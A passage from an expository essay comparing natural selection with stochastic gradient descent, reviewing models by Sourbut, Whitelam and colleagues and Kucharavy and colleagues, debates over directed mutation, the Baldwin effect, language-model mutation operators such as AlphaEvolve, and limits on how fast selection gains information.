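where V|g|² is the variance in log fitness. If that variance is 0.01, which means that individuals typically differ from the average by about 10% in fitness, and there are 1,000 traits, the error is as large as the selective move in a population of 100,000. In a population of 1,000, it is ten times as large. The population still moves uphill on average, but most of its movement in any one generation is sideways.

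## Whether mutation and selection amount to gradient descent

A population can also evolve with hardly any variation. If mutations are rare enough, each mutant either dies out or takes over before the next one appears. The population then lacks the spread of types needed to fit a slope, so information about the slope can come only from which mutants succeed. Several researchers have proved that such a search still moves along the gradient on average. Some of them call it equivalent to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but whether it is depends on what equivalence requires besides a matching average.

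### Sourbut's proof

Oliver Sourbut's model is a cell that divides into an exact copy of itself and a mutant, one of which becomes the next parent. The genotype is a list of numbers x, and a fixed function f gives it a score. The mutant's chance of winning depends only on how far its score exceeds the copy's, and never falls as that difference grows. If the copy wins, the cell divides again, and this continues until a mutant wins. The winning mutation m is one step of the search. The proof that the average step points up the gradient runs as follows:

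1. The probability that a mutation m becomes the next step is proportional to its chance of arising times its chance of winning.
2. If m is tiny, the difference in score is the length of m times the slope in its direction. It therefore depends only on the mutation's length and its angle to the gradient.
3. Mutations with the same length and angle form a ring around the gradient. All of them are equally likely to arise and to win, so their sideways parts cancel.
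4. The mutations m and −m are equally likely to arise, but the one that points uphill is at least as likely to win.

For example, the gradient of the hill h = 100 − x² − y² has a length of 10 at the point (3, 4). Suppose four mutations of length 0.01 are equally likely, pointing uphill, downhill and to either side, and a mutant with a height advantage of D wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−D)). The uphill mutant then wins 52.5% of its contests, the downhill one 47.5% and the other two 50%. The average of the steps taken is 0.00025 straight uphill, one fortieth of the length of each step.

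### What the assumptions exclude

Sourbut acknowledges that none of the assumptions is wholly true of living things. The most important is the fixed fitness function. Without it, each step can still follow a gradient, but the steps need not all increase the same function. Biologists describe this case with the canonical equation of adaptive dynamics, which *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) presents as the limit of a large population with rare and ever smaller mutations. The population stays uniform, and its traits follow the gradient of invasion fitness until that gradient vanishes. *A rigorous model study of the adaptative dynamics of Mendelian diploids* (2011) derives the same limit for sexual organisms and says that the population always moves uphill on the current landscape. In the earlier example of aggression and vigilance, the landscape changes with every step, so the population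 moves in a circle even though each step is uphill. Sourbut compares such cases to programs that learn by playing against themselves.

A real genome is also discrete. A gene of 1,000 bases has 3,000 mutants that differ from it by one base, with nothing in between, so fitness can differ between them but has no gradient. The proof better describes traits like height, to which many genes each contribute a little.

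If mutations are not equally likely in every direction, the average step no longer points along the gradient. If mutations vary a plant's height twice as widely as its flower size, the same slope moves height four times as fast, because the average step in each trait is proportional to the variance of its mutations. *Beyond Backpropagation* (Zhao, 2026) trains neural networks by changing one randomly chosen parameter at a time and keeping the change if the loss does not rise. When the changes are tiny, every parameter moves at the same average speed whatever its slope, so the average step is about 37° from the gradient if the slopes are normally distributed. A bias in the mutations themselves does more damage. If mutations make flowers smaller on average, the average step includes shrinkage unrelated to fitness.

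The effect of an ordinary-sized mutation depends on more than the slope. From (3, 4), which is 5 units from the summit, a mutation of more than 10 units in any direction lands lower. On a more rugged surface, a large mutation can jump over a valley that would stop gradient descent. Zhao trained some networks solely by setting parameters to zero and keeping each deletion that did no harm. These networks learned to classify all their training images correctly, even though deletions are not small steps along a gradient.

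The remaining assumptions exclude competition between several mutants and the mixing of their genes. In an asexual population, two good mutations in different individuals can't combine, so one may lose just because the other arose at the same time. Sourbut sketches a second version of the proof in which recombination solves this problem by letting each mutation succeed or fail by its own effect. The successful mutations add up to a step that points uphill on average. This version still requires tiny mutations and a fixed fitness function, and it excludes the formation of new species.

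### Learning rate and noise

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, calculate both the speed and the direction of the search. They add a random number with mean zero and variance σ² to every parameter of a neural network. They keep the change if the loss U does not rise, and keep it with probability e^(−βΔU) if U rises by ΔU. A larger β therefore makes the search less likely to keep a change that raises the loss.

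The average step follows from a short argument. If the program kept every mutation, the average step would be zero. It rejects a small fraction of the mutations that point up the slope of the loss, in proportion to how much they raise it. The average step is therefore minus the average rejected mutation, which for tiny mutations is (βσ²/2)∇U, where ∇U is the gradient of the loss. With time measured in trials, each parameter follows

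dx_i/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∂U/∂x_i + Gaussian noise of variance σ².

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus noise. For example, if β is 10, σ is 0.001 and the slope is 10, the average step is 0.00005 per trial, while the noise is typically 0.001. After 400 trials, the slope and the noise have each moved the parameter by about 0.02. After 40,000, the slope has moved it by 2 and the noise by about 0.2.

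If the program keeps only changes that do not raise the loss, it is essentially the random-step search described earlier. Its average step has a fixed length, here σ/√(2π). Whitelam and colleagues compare this with clipped gradient descent, which limits the length of each step. The variance of the noise falls to σ²/2 because the program rejects half of the mutations.

With a finite β, the noise also keeps the search from settling at the minimum, because the long-run probability of a set of parameters is proportional to e^(−βU). In a quadratic bowl with d parameters, the loss averages d/(2β) above its minimum. The paper's formula for the average fall in loss omits this effect, although the effect doesn't become relatively smaller as the mutations shrink.

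In the first test, a network with 90 parameters learned a sine curve, and the program kept a mutation only if it did not raise the loss. The mutations had a standard deviation of about 0.0000025, and ten trials corresponded to one step of gradient descent. Single runs stayed close to the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs was closer still, except for some of the largest parameters. The runs stayed close because the mutations were so small. Over ten million trials, the average steps add up to a path of length 10, while the noise shifts the network's parameters by a total distance of only about 0.05.

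A network with 7,489 parameters and eight hidden layers gave similar results, but the correspondence broke down when the mutations were 1,000 times as large. Larger mutations can still train a network, though by a different path, until they become too large to help. In another test, with β at 1,000, the program also accepted some harmful mutations. Single runs looked little like gradient descent. The average of 1,000 runs still roughly followed it, but that average has limited relevance to a species, which has only one history.

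### Replacing the temperature with a population

Grimmer objects that this acceptance rule comes from statistical physics, where 1/β is a temperature, not from population genetics. We can instead use the Moran model, in which a population of N individuals replaces one member at a time. A neutral mutant takes over with probability 1/N. If its log fitness is higher by a tiny amount s, the probability is about 1/N + s/2. The 1/N term doesn't affect the average step because it is the same for every mutation. The s/2 term makes the average step per mutant σ²/2 times the gradient of log fitness.

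The noise comes from random mutations and genetic drift, and its variance is σ²/N per mutant. Both the average step and this variance are 1/N of what Whitelam and colleagues' equation gives when β equals N. The population therefore behaves like their network but needs N mutants for each of the network's trials. *Adaptive dynamics in logistic branching populations* (2007) derives an equation of the same form from a detailed model of births and deaths, with one term for the fitness gradient and another for drift.

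Biologists have criticised the assumption of rare mutations more than any other in adaptive dynamics, according to *Convergence of population processes with small and frequent mutations* (2023). One reply is that only mutations that change the phenotype and leave the organism viable should count when judging how rare mutations are. The paper derives the canonical equation for frequent but small mutations, and shows that the population's mean trait then follows the gradient. *A stochastic field theory for the evolution of quantitative traits* obtains similar dynamics for finite populations under rare mutation and strong selection, but notes that its derivation is heuristic because it takes several limits at once.

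### The best of many mutants

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, start from a model by the geneticists John Gillespie and Allen Orr. In this model, the environment of a well-adapted population changes, but the population's genotype is still fitter than nearly all others, so only a few of its mutants are improvements. Selection is strong and mutations are rare, so each mutation spreads or disappears according to its own effect on fitness. Kucharavy and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that draws N random changes of limited length, scores each one separately on a sample of the data and keeps the best.

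They prove that, as N grows without limit and the permitted length shrinks to zero, the chosen change converges to the step SGD would take on the same data. The surface must be smooth and its gradient nonzero. This happens because the surface is a flat slope on a small enough scale, so the best point within a given distance is straight uphill, and a large enough sample will contain a point as close to it as we like.

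Two features of the theorem weaken the connection with biology. The proof sets the permitted length equal to the length of the SGD step, which would not be available to a search without gradients. The algorithm also always keeps the best mutant, whereas in Gillespie and Orr's model any beneficial mutant can take over, with a probability proportional to its advantage.

In the main experiment, a network with 9,854 parameters learned to recognise handwritten digits. The algorithm tried 20 mutants per step, with settings copied from SGD, and accuracy passed 60% after 800 steps. The method can therefore learn, but even simple networks trained by backpropagation usually exceed 95% on this task. Kucharavy and colleagues also tested random changes at different stages of training. About half of the changes improved a network with random parameters, and none improved a fully trained one. When they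 gave a trained network new kinds of digit to learn, a minority of the changes helped, as Gillespie and Orr's model predicts for a population in a new environment.

### nostalgebraist's objections

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist disputes Sourbut's use of the word "equivalence". In SGD the noise comes from the random batches of data, whereas in Sourbut's model the gradient is exact and the noise comes from random mutations. *Stochastic gradient descent on the epigenetic landscape* (2026), which models how cells change state, makes the same distinction between noise from sampling data and noise added directly to the movement.

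The difference affects how parameters move together. Suppose that half of the examples push two parameters up by equal amounts, and the other half push both down by the same amount. The average slope is zero, so SGD moves the parameters at random, but always up together or down together. Random mutations that win are just as likely to raise one parameter and lower the other as to move both the same way.

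Sourbut replies that varied environments could take the place of the data. Each contest would then be a noisy test of average fitness and could produce the same correlations. Whether it does depends on how long each environment lasts. Suppose raising two traits is good in wet years and bad in dry ones, and the two kinds of year are equally common. Suppose also that a mutant wins whenever it is fitter. If a new year is drawn at random for each mutant, every possible mutation wins half the time, and the winners show no correlation. If one kind of weather lasts for hundreds of mutants, the two traits rise and fall together, much as under SGD. Kucharavy and colleagues' algorithm resembles the second case, because it tests many mutants on the same data.

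nostalgebraist also objects that the learning rate in Sourbut's model can depend on the length of the gradient, and asks when it would be constant. For tiny mutations, it is constant whenever the probability of winning changes smoothly as the mutant's advantage passes through zero. If P(D) is the probability of winning with an advantage of D, the average step is then σ² × P′(0)/P(0) times the gradient. This covers the four-mutant example and the Moran model. It doesn't cover a rule under which any improvement wins, however slight, since the average step then has a fixed length.

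Sourbut considers step sizes a minor detail, because many widely used optimisers, such as Adam, change them anyway. nostalgebraist draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that people keep inventing optimisers because the differences between them matter. Who is right depends on what the comparison is used for. Step size doesn't matter to the claim that selection tends uphill, but it does matter to claims about how fast selection climbs or which of several peaks it reaches.

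The most serious objection is that the model's assumptions guarantee the result. Mutations in the model favour no direction and are too small for curvature to matter. Only the gradient supplies a direction, so the average step has to lie along it. By this standard, nostalgebraist argues, nearly every optimiser that uses scores or slopes would be equivalent to gradient descent. That is correct, and it explains why models from physics and genetics lead to such similar equations. The agreement shows that the result is robust, but it is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

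Sourbut points out that the proof assumes only that fitter variants tend to win, and derives the gradient from that. The result is also stronger than nostalgebraist's summary that both processes search locally and involve randomness. Sourbut later accepted that "SGD" without qualification could mislead, and placed the models in a wider class of stochastic gradient methods. The table shows how much of SGD each model reproduces when mutations are tiny.

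| Model | Average step | Source of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | a constant times the gradient | random samples of data |
| Sourbut | along the gradient, with a length that depends on the selection rule | random mutations |
| Whitelam and colleagues, finite β | βσ²/2 times the gradient | random mutations |
| Whitelam and colleagues, no increase in loss allowed | along the gradient, with a fixed length | random mutations |
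| Moran population | σ²/2 times the gradient of log fitness, per mutant | random mutations and drift |
| Kucharavy and colleagues, unlimited mutants | the SGD step, if the length is set to match | random samples of data |

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) makes the comparison in the other direction and counts SGD as a form of cumulative selection on parameters. It acknowledges the objection that the variation in SGD is not completely random, because the gradient biases it, but argues that such cases still satisfy Lewontin's conditions, though we wouldn't call them natural selection. The bias has a large practical effect, because SGD computes a good direction before it moves, while a search by mutation has to try directions and reject many. In the table, the averages for Sourbut's model and for Kucharavy and colleagues' algorithm leave out the rejected trials, while those for Whitelam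 and colleagues' network and the Moran population count them as steps of length zero.

### How rarely a mutation lies near the gradient

Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the share of random directions that lie within a given angle of the gradient. In d dimensions, it is the area of a cap on a sphere divided by the area of the whole sphere. The share within an angle α is

½ I((d − 1)/2, ½) evaluated at sin²α,

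where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, a standard function in statistics. The formula gives the following figures. The last column is the typical distance that a mutation moves directly up or down the slope, as a share of its length.

| Variables | Within 30° of the gradient | Within 80° | Typical movement along the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 6 | 44% | 71% |
| 10 | 1 in 3,500 | 30% | 32% |
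| 100 | 1 in 10³¹ | 4% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 4 × 10³⁰² | 1 in 62 million | 3% |

On a uniform slope, half of all mutations are improvements, whatever the number of variables, and the average of the successful mutations points exactly along the gradient. But with 1,000 variables, nearly every individual mutation is almost perpendicular to the gradient. If selection keeps only improvements, the search needs about 2.5√d trials to move one mutation's length along the gradient, where d is the number of variables. That is 25 trials for 100 variables and 79 for 1,000.

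Curvature further increases the number of trials needed, because sideways movement then increases the loss. Suppose that the loss is the squared distance from the bottom of a round bowl, and that a mutant replaces its parent only if its loss is lower. At the best mutation size, 27% of mutants succeed, and each trial removes on average about 0.4/d of the remaining loss, where d is the number of variables. Halving the loss therefore takes about 1.7d trials, or 1,700 for 1,000 variables. Gradient descent with the right step size reaches the bottom in one step, which takes about as much computation as three trials. The best mutation size is also proportional to the distance from the bottom, so a search with mutations of constant size would eventually slow down even more.

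Kucharavy and colleagues accept that it is unrealistic for a mutation to come within 30° of the gradient in more than 100 dimensions, but argue that it doesn't need to, because SGD's own steps vary widely in direction. In their network, the gradients for different batches of four images were most often about 80° apart. They suggest that a mutation needs to land near only one of the many steps that SGD might take.

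This argument underestimates how much SGD's steps have in common. If the errors of two batches are independent and their gradients are 80° apart, each gradient is about 65° from the gradient for all the data. In a network with about 10,000 parameters, fewer than 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰ random mutations come that close. Even the best of 20 mutants is typically about 89° from the gradient. The search works because that slight uphill movement adds up over many steps, as long as the sideways movement does little harm.

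Kucharavy and colleagues also found that the angles between helpful mutations were indistinguishable from those between random ones, and concluded that averaging helpful mutations is probably undesirable. On a smooth slope, however, averaging helps, as it did in the Sudoku and Countdown experiments described earlier. Averaging nearly perpendicular improvements preserves the uphill part they share, while their sideways parts mostly cancel.

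Efficient programming can make up for much of the extra computing time that mutation and selection need. Zhao used mutation to train a five-layer network with 335,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, which took about 2.5 million trials and two and a half hours. Backpropagation took 100 steps and 23 minutes, and both methods were about 98% accurate. Zhao's program made 25,000 trials for every step of backpropagation but took only six or seven times as long, because it stored the results of the earlier layers and recalculated only what a mutation could change. Natural selection can't save work this way because it has to test every mutation in a whole organism.

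## Whether mutations carry information about what is better

The proofs in the previous section assumed that mutations are equally likely in every direction, so all the information about the slope came from selection. A search can also use information earlier, when it proposes candidates, as stochastic gradient descent and CMA-ES do. Biologists usually call mutation random in a narrow sense that does not necessarily rule out something similar in nature.

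### What "random mutation" means

Random mutations need not be equally likely. *The importance of genes does not predict their mutation rate* (Radrizzani and Hurst, 2026) reports a roughly tenfold difference between the three-letter DNA sequences that mutate most and least often in the bacterium *E. coli*. Most mutations that have any effect are also harmful.

Biologists deny that a mutation becomes more likely because it would be useful. Suppose that mutation A, which is useful in cold places, arises once in 100 million births, and mutation B, which is useful in hot places, arises once in a billion. If A arises ten times as often as B in both places, mutation is random in this sense. It is still random if strong sunlight makes both arise five times as often. Mutation would be directed if environments tended to raise the rate of whichever mutation was useful there, relative to the others.

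*Evolutionary honing in and mutational replacement* notes that biologists also use "random" to mean accidental, as when radiation damages DNA. The paper rejects both descriptions, arguing that mutations depend on information in the genome but are not direct responses to need. The comparison with search algorithms depends mainly on whether mutation responds to need.

### The fluctuation test

In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück investigated how *E. coli* becomes resistant to a virus that kills it. When they exposed bacteria to the virus, a few survived and formed colonies. Either the virus had caused these cells to mutate, or they had mutated before they encountered it. The two hypotheses predict different amounts of variation between cultures.

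For example, suppose that each culture grows from one cell to about a million in 20 doublings, and that each new cell has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming resistant. A mutation in the last doubling leaves one resistant cell, while a mutation ten doublings earlier leaves 1,024. Cultures average 21 resistant cells, but about 12% have none and about one in 120 has more than 250. If the virus caused the mutations instead, every cell would have the same small chance of mutating on exposure. With the same average, nearly all cultures would then have between 10 and 35 resistant cells.

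Luria and Delbrück compared many independent cultures with repeated samples from a single culture, a design that *Isolating Escherichia coli strains for recombinant protein production* describes. The repeated samples showed how much the counts varied through sampling alone. According to *Lamarck redux and other false arguments against SARS‐CoV‐2 vaccination*, some independent cultures had many survivors and others had few or none, as we would expect if the mutations arose before selection.

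The experiment showed that resistance can arise without the virus, but it was a poor test of whether bacteria ever respond to need, because a lethal virus gives them little time to do so. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, add that a different strain might have given results harder to interpret, because biologists have since discovered other ways bacteria resist viruses. Some bacteria use the CRISPR system, which copies pieces of a virus's DNA into the bacterium's genome, where its descendants inherit them. This heritable change responds to a present threat, though only through machinery that earlier selection produced.

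### The dispute over directed mutation

In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues reopened the question by studying starving bacteria, which can survive for some time. In the version of the experiment that became standard, the cells have a faulty gene for digesting lactose, and lactose is their only food. Cells that could grow on it kept appearing after the experiment began, apparently too many for all of them to have mutated beforehand. Cairns and colleagues suggested that "bacteria can choose which mutations they should produce" (quoted in Radrizzani and Hurst).

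If the cells had chosen their mutations, useless mutations should not have become more common as well. But *In Times of Stress, Mutate Early and Often* (2004) notes that many useless ones also occurred. The dispute then moved to the cause of the extra mutations, for which biologists proposed two mechanisms:

- Starvation triggers stress responses that raise the mutation rate.
- The faulty gene still works slightly, so cells with many copies of it can grow slowly. A colony of 100,000 such cells with 20 copies each contains two million copies of the gene, and an ordinary mutation need repair only one.

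Hastings, Slack and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Amplification and Point Mutation Are Independent Mechanisms*, argued that extra copies and repaired genes arise separately. In support, *The σE stress response is required for stress-induced mutation and amplification* cites an experiment in which disabling one enzyme eliminated the extra copies without reducing the number of repaired genes. Neither mechanism requires directed mutations. *Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress* explains that in both mechanisms, mutations occur independently of their effect on fitness.

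Stress-induced mutation is like a search that tries more changes when its current candidate is doing badly. It uses information about when to change, but not about which changes would help. A few biologists still defend directed mutation. *Insertion Sequence (IS) Element-Mediated Activating Mutations* cites as an example a mobile piece of DNA that activates *E. coli*'s genes for using glycerol, but acknowledges that most geneticists reject the idea.

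### Mutation rates in thale cress

Mutation rates could instead reflect general information about where changes are dangerous. Monroe, Srikant and colleagues (2022), in *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana*, reported evidence of this in thale cress. They counted mutations within individual plants and in lines where each generation grew from one randomly chosen seed, so that selection could remove very few mutations. The mutation rate was 58% lower within genes than in the DNA between them. Essential genes had a rate 37% lower. They suggested that a chemical mark common in these genes attracts DNA repair proteins.

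Wang, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Re-evaluating evidence for adaptive mutation rate variation*, argued that most of the supposed mutations were errors in reading the DNA. Only 160 of 4,322 passed conventional quality checks, and simulated errors produced the same drop in mutation rate around genes. When they used only filtered data, essential genes no longer had a lower rate. Monroe, Murray and colleagues (2023) replied that this test had too few mutations to detect a difference. They reanalysed more than 10,000 inherited mutations from several studies and again found lower rates in genes generally and in essential genes. The reduction within genes disappeared in plants that lacked a particular repair protein, a result that reading errors would not easily explain.

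Later work supports parts of both positions. Waneka, Pate and colleagues (2024), including Monroe, used a more accurate method in *Exploring the Relationship Between Gene Expression and Low-Frequency Somatic Mutations in Arabidopsis* and found only seven mutations in six samples from normal plants. They concluded that earlier counts of mutations within plants were too high. But *Spatial variation in the mutation rate within the plant shoot apical meristem* found that potato DNA mutates two to four times as often between genes as within them. Meyer and Schmitz (2026) found in *Mutational consequences of perturbing DNA repair and chromatin state in Arabidopsis* that only one repair pathway specifically targets genes, and that this pathway responds to a gene being read.

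There is therefore fairly good evidence that plant genes have lower mutation rates, but weaker evidence that essential genes get extra protection. The pattern is not general either. Radrizzani and Hurst found no lower rate in the essential genes of *E. coli* or yeast. In humans, Barroso and Ragsdale (*Strong correlations between mutation rates and selective constraint in the human genome?*, 2026) found higher estimated rates in protein-coding genes than in neutral DNA, though they warn that biased estimates could explain the difference.

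Charlesworth and Jensen (2022), in *Population Genetic Considerations Regarding Evidence for Biased Mutation Rates in Arabidopsis thaliana*, point out that uneven rates don't make mutations more likely when selection favours them. They also doubt that the bias would increase the proportion of helpful mutations, as the comparison with loaded dice implies. Halving a gene's mutation rate halves both its helpful and its harmful mutations. The overall proportion of helpful mutations could still rise if essential genes had less room for improvement than others. Suppose essential genes produce 100 harmful mutations and one helpful one, while the other genes produce 100 harmful and five helpful. Halving the rate in essential genes changes the overall ratio of harmful to helpful mutations from 33:1 to 27:1. But the bias would be the same whichever changes the present environment favoured.

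### Variation shaped by past selection

Selection can also change what mutations do by changing development, which affects how a mutation alters the body. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) gives the example of height. If each limb's length changes independently, becoming taller takes several mutations, and an animal with unequal limbs may do worse in the meantime. But if one mutation lengthens all the limbs together, each increase in height can be an improvement.

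A small model shows how selection can create such a link. Suppose two genes have values x₁ and x₂, and each affects both of two traits:

y₁ = x₁ + wx₂ and y₂ = x₂ + wx₁.

The strength of the link, w, is also heritable. If fitness has slopes s₁ and s₂ on the two traits, its slope on w is s₁x₂ + s₂x₁. Suppose the environment alternates between favouring high values of both traits and low values of both. Once the genes have adapted, s₁, s₂, x₁ and x₂ are all positive in the first environment and all negative in the second, so both products are positive in either one. Selection therefore strengthens the link in both environments, except for a while after each switch, until the genes catch up. The values of x₁ and x₂ go up and down, while w accumulates information about what the environments have in common.

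Suppose w has reached 0.8 and each slope has a size of 1. The table shows how much fitness changes when a mutation adds 0.1 to x₁.

| What the environment favours | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Both traits larger | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| Both traits smaller | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| First trait larger, second smaller | +0.10 | +0.02 |

The link stores a regularity in earlier objectives, so it helps if the new environment resembles the old ones and hinders if the new environment favours changing the traits in opposite directions. It doesn't indicate whether the traits should now be larger or smaller, because mutations that raise x₁ are no more likely than those that lower it.

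*The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"* (Watson, Wagner and colleagues, 2014) studies how selection alters correlations between traits, and so the variation available to later selection. In Lande's equation, such a change would appear in the matrix G. *How Can Evolution Learn?* (Watson and Szathmáry, 2016) argues that evolution can therefore learn in the formal sense used in learning theory. A summary from the University of Southampton suggests that evolution may be able to "anticipate" what will be useful. That is reasonable if it means that evolution generalises from past environments, as a trained neural network generalises from its examples, but not if it means that mutations reflect a need that has never arisen before.

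### Learning within a lifetime

Learning can guide evolution even when mutations carry no information about what is better. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulated organisms with 20 possible connections in their brains. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of connections improves fitness, so the fitness landscape is flat apart from a single spike. Each connection has a gene with three alleles. Allele 1 makes the connection, allele 0 leaves it out, and allele ? leaves a switch that the organism can set for itself.

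During its life, each organism tries up to 1,000 random settings of its switches, and keeps the good pattern if it finds it. Its fitness is then 1 + 19n/1,000, where n is the number of trials it has left. If it never finds the pattern, its fitness is 1. Its offspring inherit its alleles but not its settings. An organism with even one wrong allele cannot find the good pattern. For organisms with no wrong alleles, the fitness formula gives the following figures.

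| Connections set correctly by genes | Left to learning | Chance of success | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 5 | 15 | 3% | 1.29 |
| 10 | 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 15 | 5 | nearly 100% | 19.4 |
| 20 | 0 | 100% | 20 |

Without learning, only an organism with the complete pattern would have a fitness above 1. With learning, fitness rises gradually as the number of correct genes increases, because each one makes success more likely or faster. Houghton notes in a commentary that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. Evolution strategies similarly smooth a fitness landscape by averaging the scores of a parent's offspring.

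The simulation started with 1,000 organisms. Half of their alleles were ?, a quarter were 1 and a quarter were 0. The chance of having no wrong allele was 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, so only about three organisms could learn the pattern. Those that succeeded left more offspring, and the correct alleles spread. The population solved the problem after producing far fewer than a million organisms, whereas the same search without learning never solved it. Mating usually breaks up a complete set of 20 correct alleles, and learning helped partly because offspring that inherited question marks in place of some of them could still learn the rest.

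Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Selection can gradually replace learned settings with inherited ones, but only while inheriting them makes enough difference to fitness. In the table, going from 15 correct genes to 20 raises fitness by just 3%, and many question marks remained in the simulated population.

Learning reduces the number of organisms needed to find the good pattern, but not the number of trials. The first generation alone makes nearly a million learning trials, about as many as there are patterns. The advantage is still large if, as Hinton and Nowlan argue, a trial takes far fewer resources than producing a new organism. The organisms must also be able to recognise the good pattern, an ability that has to evolve first. The effect matters only where the landscape would otherwise be hard to climb, so Hinton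 and Nowlan say that it is of little interest to biologists who think natural landscapes already have gentle slopes.

### Language models as mutation operators

In programs that imitate evolution, the source of variation can use information about the goal. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for better computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and uses a language model to "mutate" some of the better ones. An evaluator, usually written by the user, runs and scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that the system returns only the best correct programs to the population, while preserving some variety.

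AlphaEvolve still selects programs using only their scores, as any genetic algorithm does, but the changes it proposes contain information that doesn't come from those scores. The language model has learned from existing code, so its changes are more likely to produce a working program than random changes to the text. This resembles developmental memory, since the information comes from earlier problems. But the user also gives the model a description of the present problem, which has no equivalent in biological mutation. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) says this description helps the model understand what the user wants.

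The search for a string of 20 ones shows how much such a description can matter. If a string has 17 ones, changing a random digit improves it 15% of the time. A language model given the goal can change a zero every time. The scoring function and the selection rule are the same in both cases. On harder problems the model's guesses are often wrong, so the search still needs the evaluator. The model's knowledge can also limit the search, because selection can't favour an approach that the model never proposes.

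Other groups have built similar systems, including EvoX (2026), which *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. It also outperformed two other open-source systems on six of nine problems when settings and budgets were matched. All of these systems select by score, so the differences in their results probably come largely from how they generate proposals and manage the population.

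People contribute information too. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months finding which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve's successes are therefore weak evidence of what selection could achieve with random mutations and a fixed score.

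## How fast selection gains information and what it can find

If mutations carry no information about what an organism needs, any information a genome gains about its environment must come from selection. Estimates of how fast selection can add this information range from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits per generation. Computer scientists have also asked which adaptations selection could find in a reasonable number of generations.

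### Measuring the information in a genome

DNA has four bases, so specifying one takes two bits. If selection fixes particular bases at n sites, it stores 2n bits, as Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) explain in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. Only one random sequence in 4ⁿ has the right base at all n sites, and the base-2 logarithm of 4ⁿ is 2n. Sites where any base would do add nothing, so the 3 billion bases of the human genome probably hold far fewer than 6 billion bits.

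More often, selection makes a version likelier without fixing it. Hledík and colleagues therefore compare what evolution would produce if it ran many times with selection and many times without. If genotype g appears with probability ψ(g) under selection and φ(g) without it, the information is

D = Σ ψ(g) log₂[ψ(g)/φ(g)].

For example, suppose a site has two versions that are equally likely without selection, and selection raises the probability of the better one to 75%. The site then holds 0.19 bits. A thousand independent sites like this hold 189 bits, even though the better version is not certain at any of them. The same formula never gives more information for phenotypes than for genotypes.

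Watkins (2008), in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, explains a similar quantity with a thought experiment. Alice, an imprisoned geneticist, can communicate only by breeding fruit flies. She chooses which flies reproduce for many generations and then releases them, and her colleague Bob catches one and reads its genome. The longest message she can reliably send is the most information that selection can put into a fly's genome.

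### Early speed limits

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, related the information gained to the fitness lost while a better allele spreads. During the spread, the population is less fit than it would be if every member already had the allele. If the allele starts at frequency p, this loss, called the substitutional load, totals −ln p over the whole spread. The information gained is −log₂ p, so each unit of load corresponds to 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits. Kimura used a load of 0.199 per generation, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation. With one generation a year, that makes roughly 10⁸ bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, when animals diversified.

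Robert Worden derived another limit in 1995, on information expressed in the phenotype, which he defends in a postscript, *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden 2022). A species gains one bit if it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed, or if the spread of its body weights around 50 kg narrows from 10 kg to 5 kg. If each pair has N offspring, of which two survive on average, selection can multiply the share of a favoured type by at most N/2 in a generation. The long-run limit is therefore about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, which is one bit for four offspring and three bits for sixteen.

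Real rates should be much lower. Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. It evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2%. At the start of a stage, one individual in 16 has the right traits by chance, and those traits take about 130 generations to spread to half the population. The ten stages take about 1,300 generations, so selection gains about 0.03 bits per generation.

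### MacKay's model

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome has G sites, each with a good or a bad version, and fitness is the number of good ones. Each generation, the population doubles and the fitter half survives.

Suppose that a share p of the versions are good and that mating shuffles them thoroughly. The number of good versions per individual then has a standard deviation of σ = √(Gp(1 − p)). The fitter half of a normal distribution averages 0.8σ above the overall mean, so selection raises the mean by that amount. Mating then restores the spread without lowering the mean, and the cycle repeats. With 10,000 sites and p at one half, σ is 50 and the mean rises by 40 good versions in a generation. (Ordinary mating between two parents restores less of the spread, which reduces the gain to about 31.)

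Without recombination, only mutation can restore the spread, and it lowers the mean. If each child has k mutations on average, it loses k(2p − 1) good versions, because mutations hit good versions more often than bad ones. The spread that builds up lets selection add √k, so the net gain per generation is

√k − k(2p − 1).

When three quarters of the versions are good, the best value of k is 1, which gains half a version per generation. Recombination gains about 35 per generation at the same point. Going from half of the versions being good to all of them takes about 2√G generations with thorough shuffling, or 200 for 10,000 sites. With mutation alone, it takes about G generations, or 10,000, even if the mutation rate is always at its best value.

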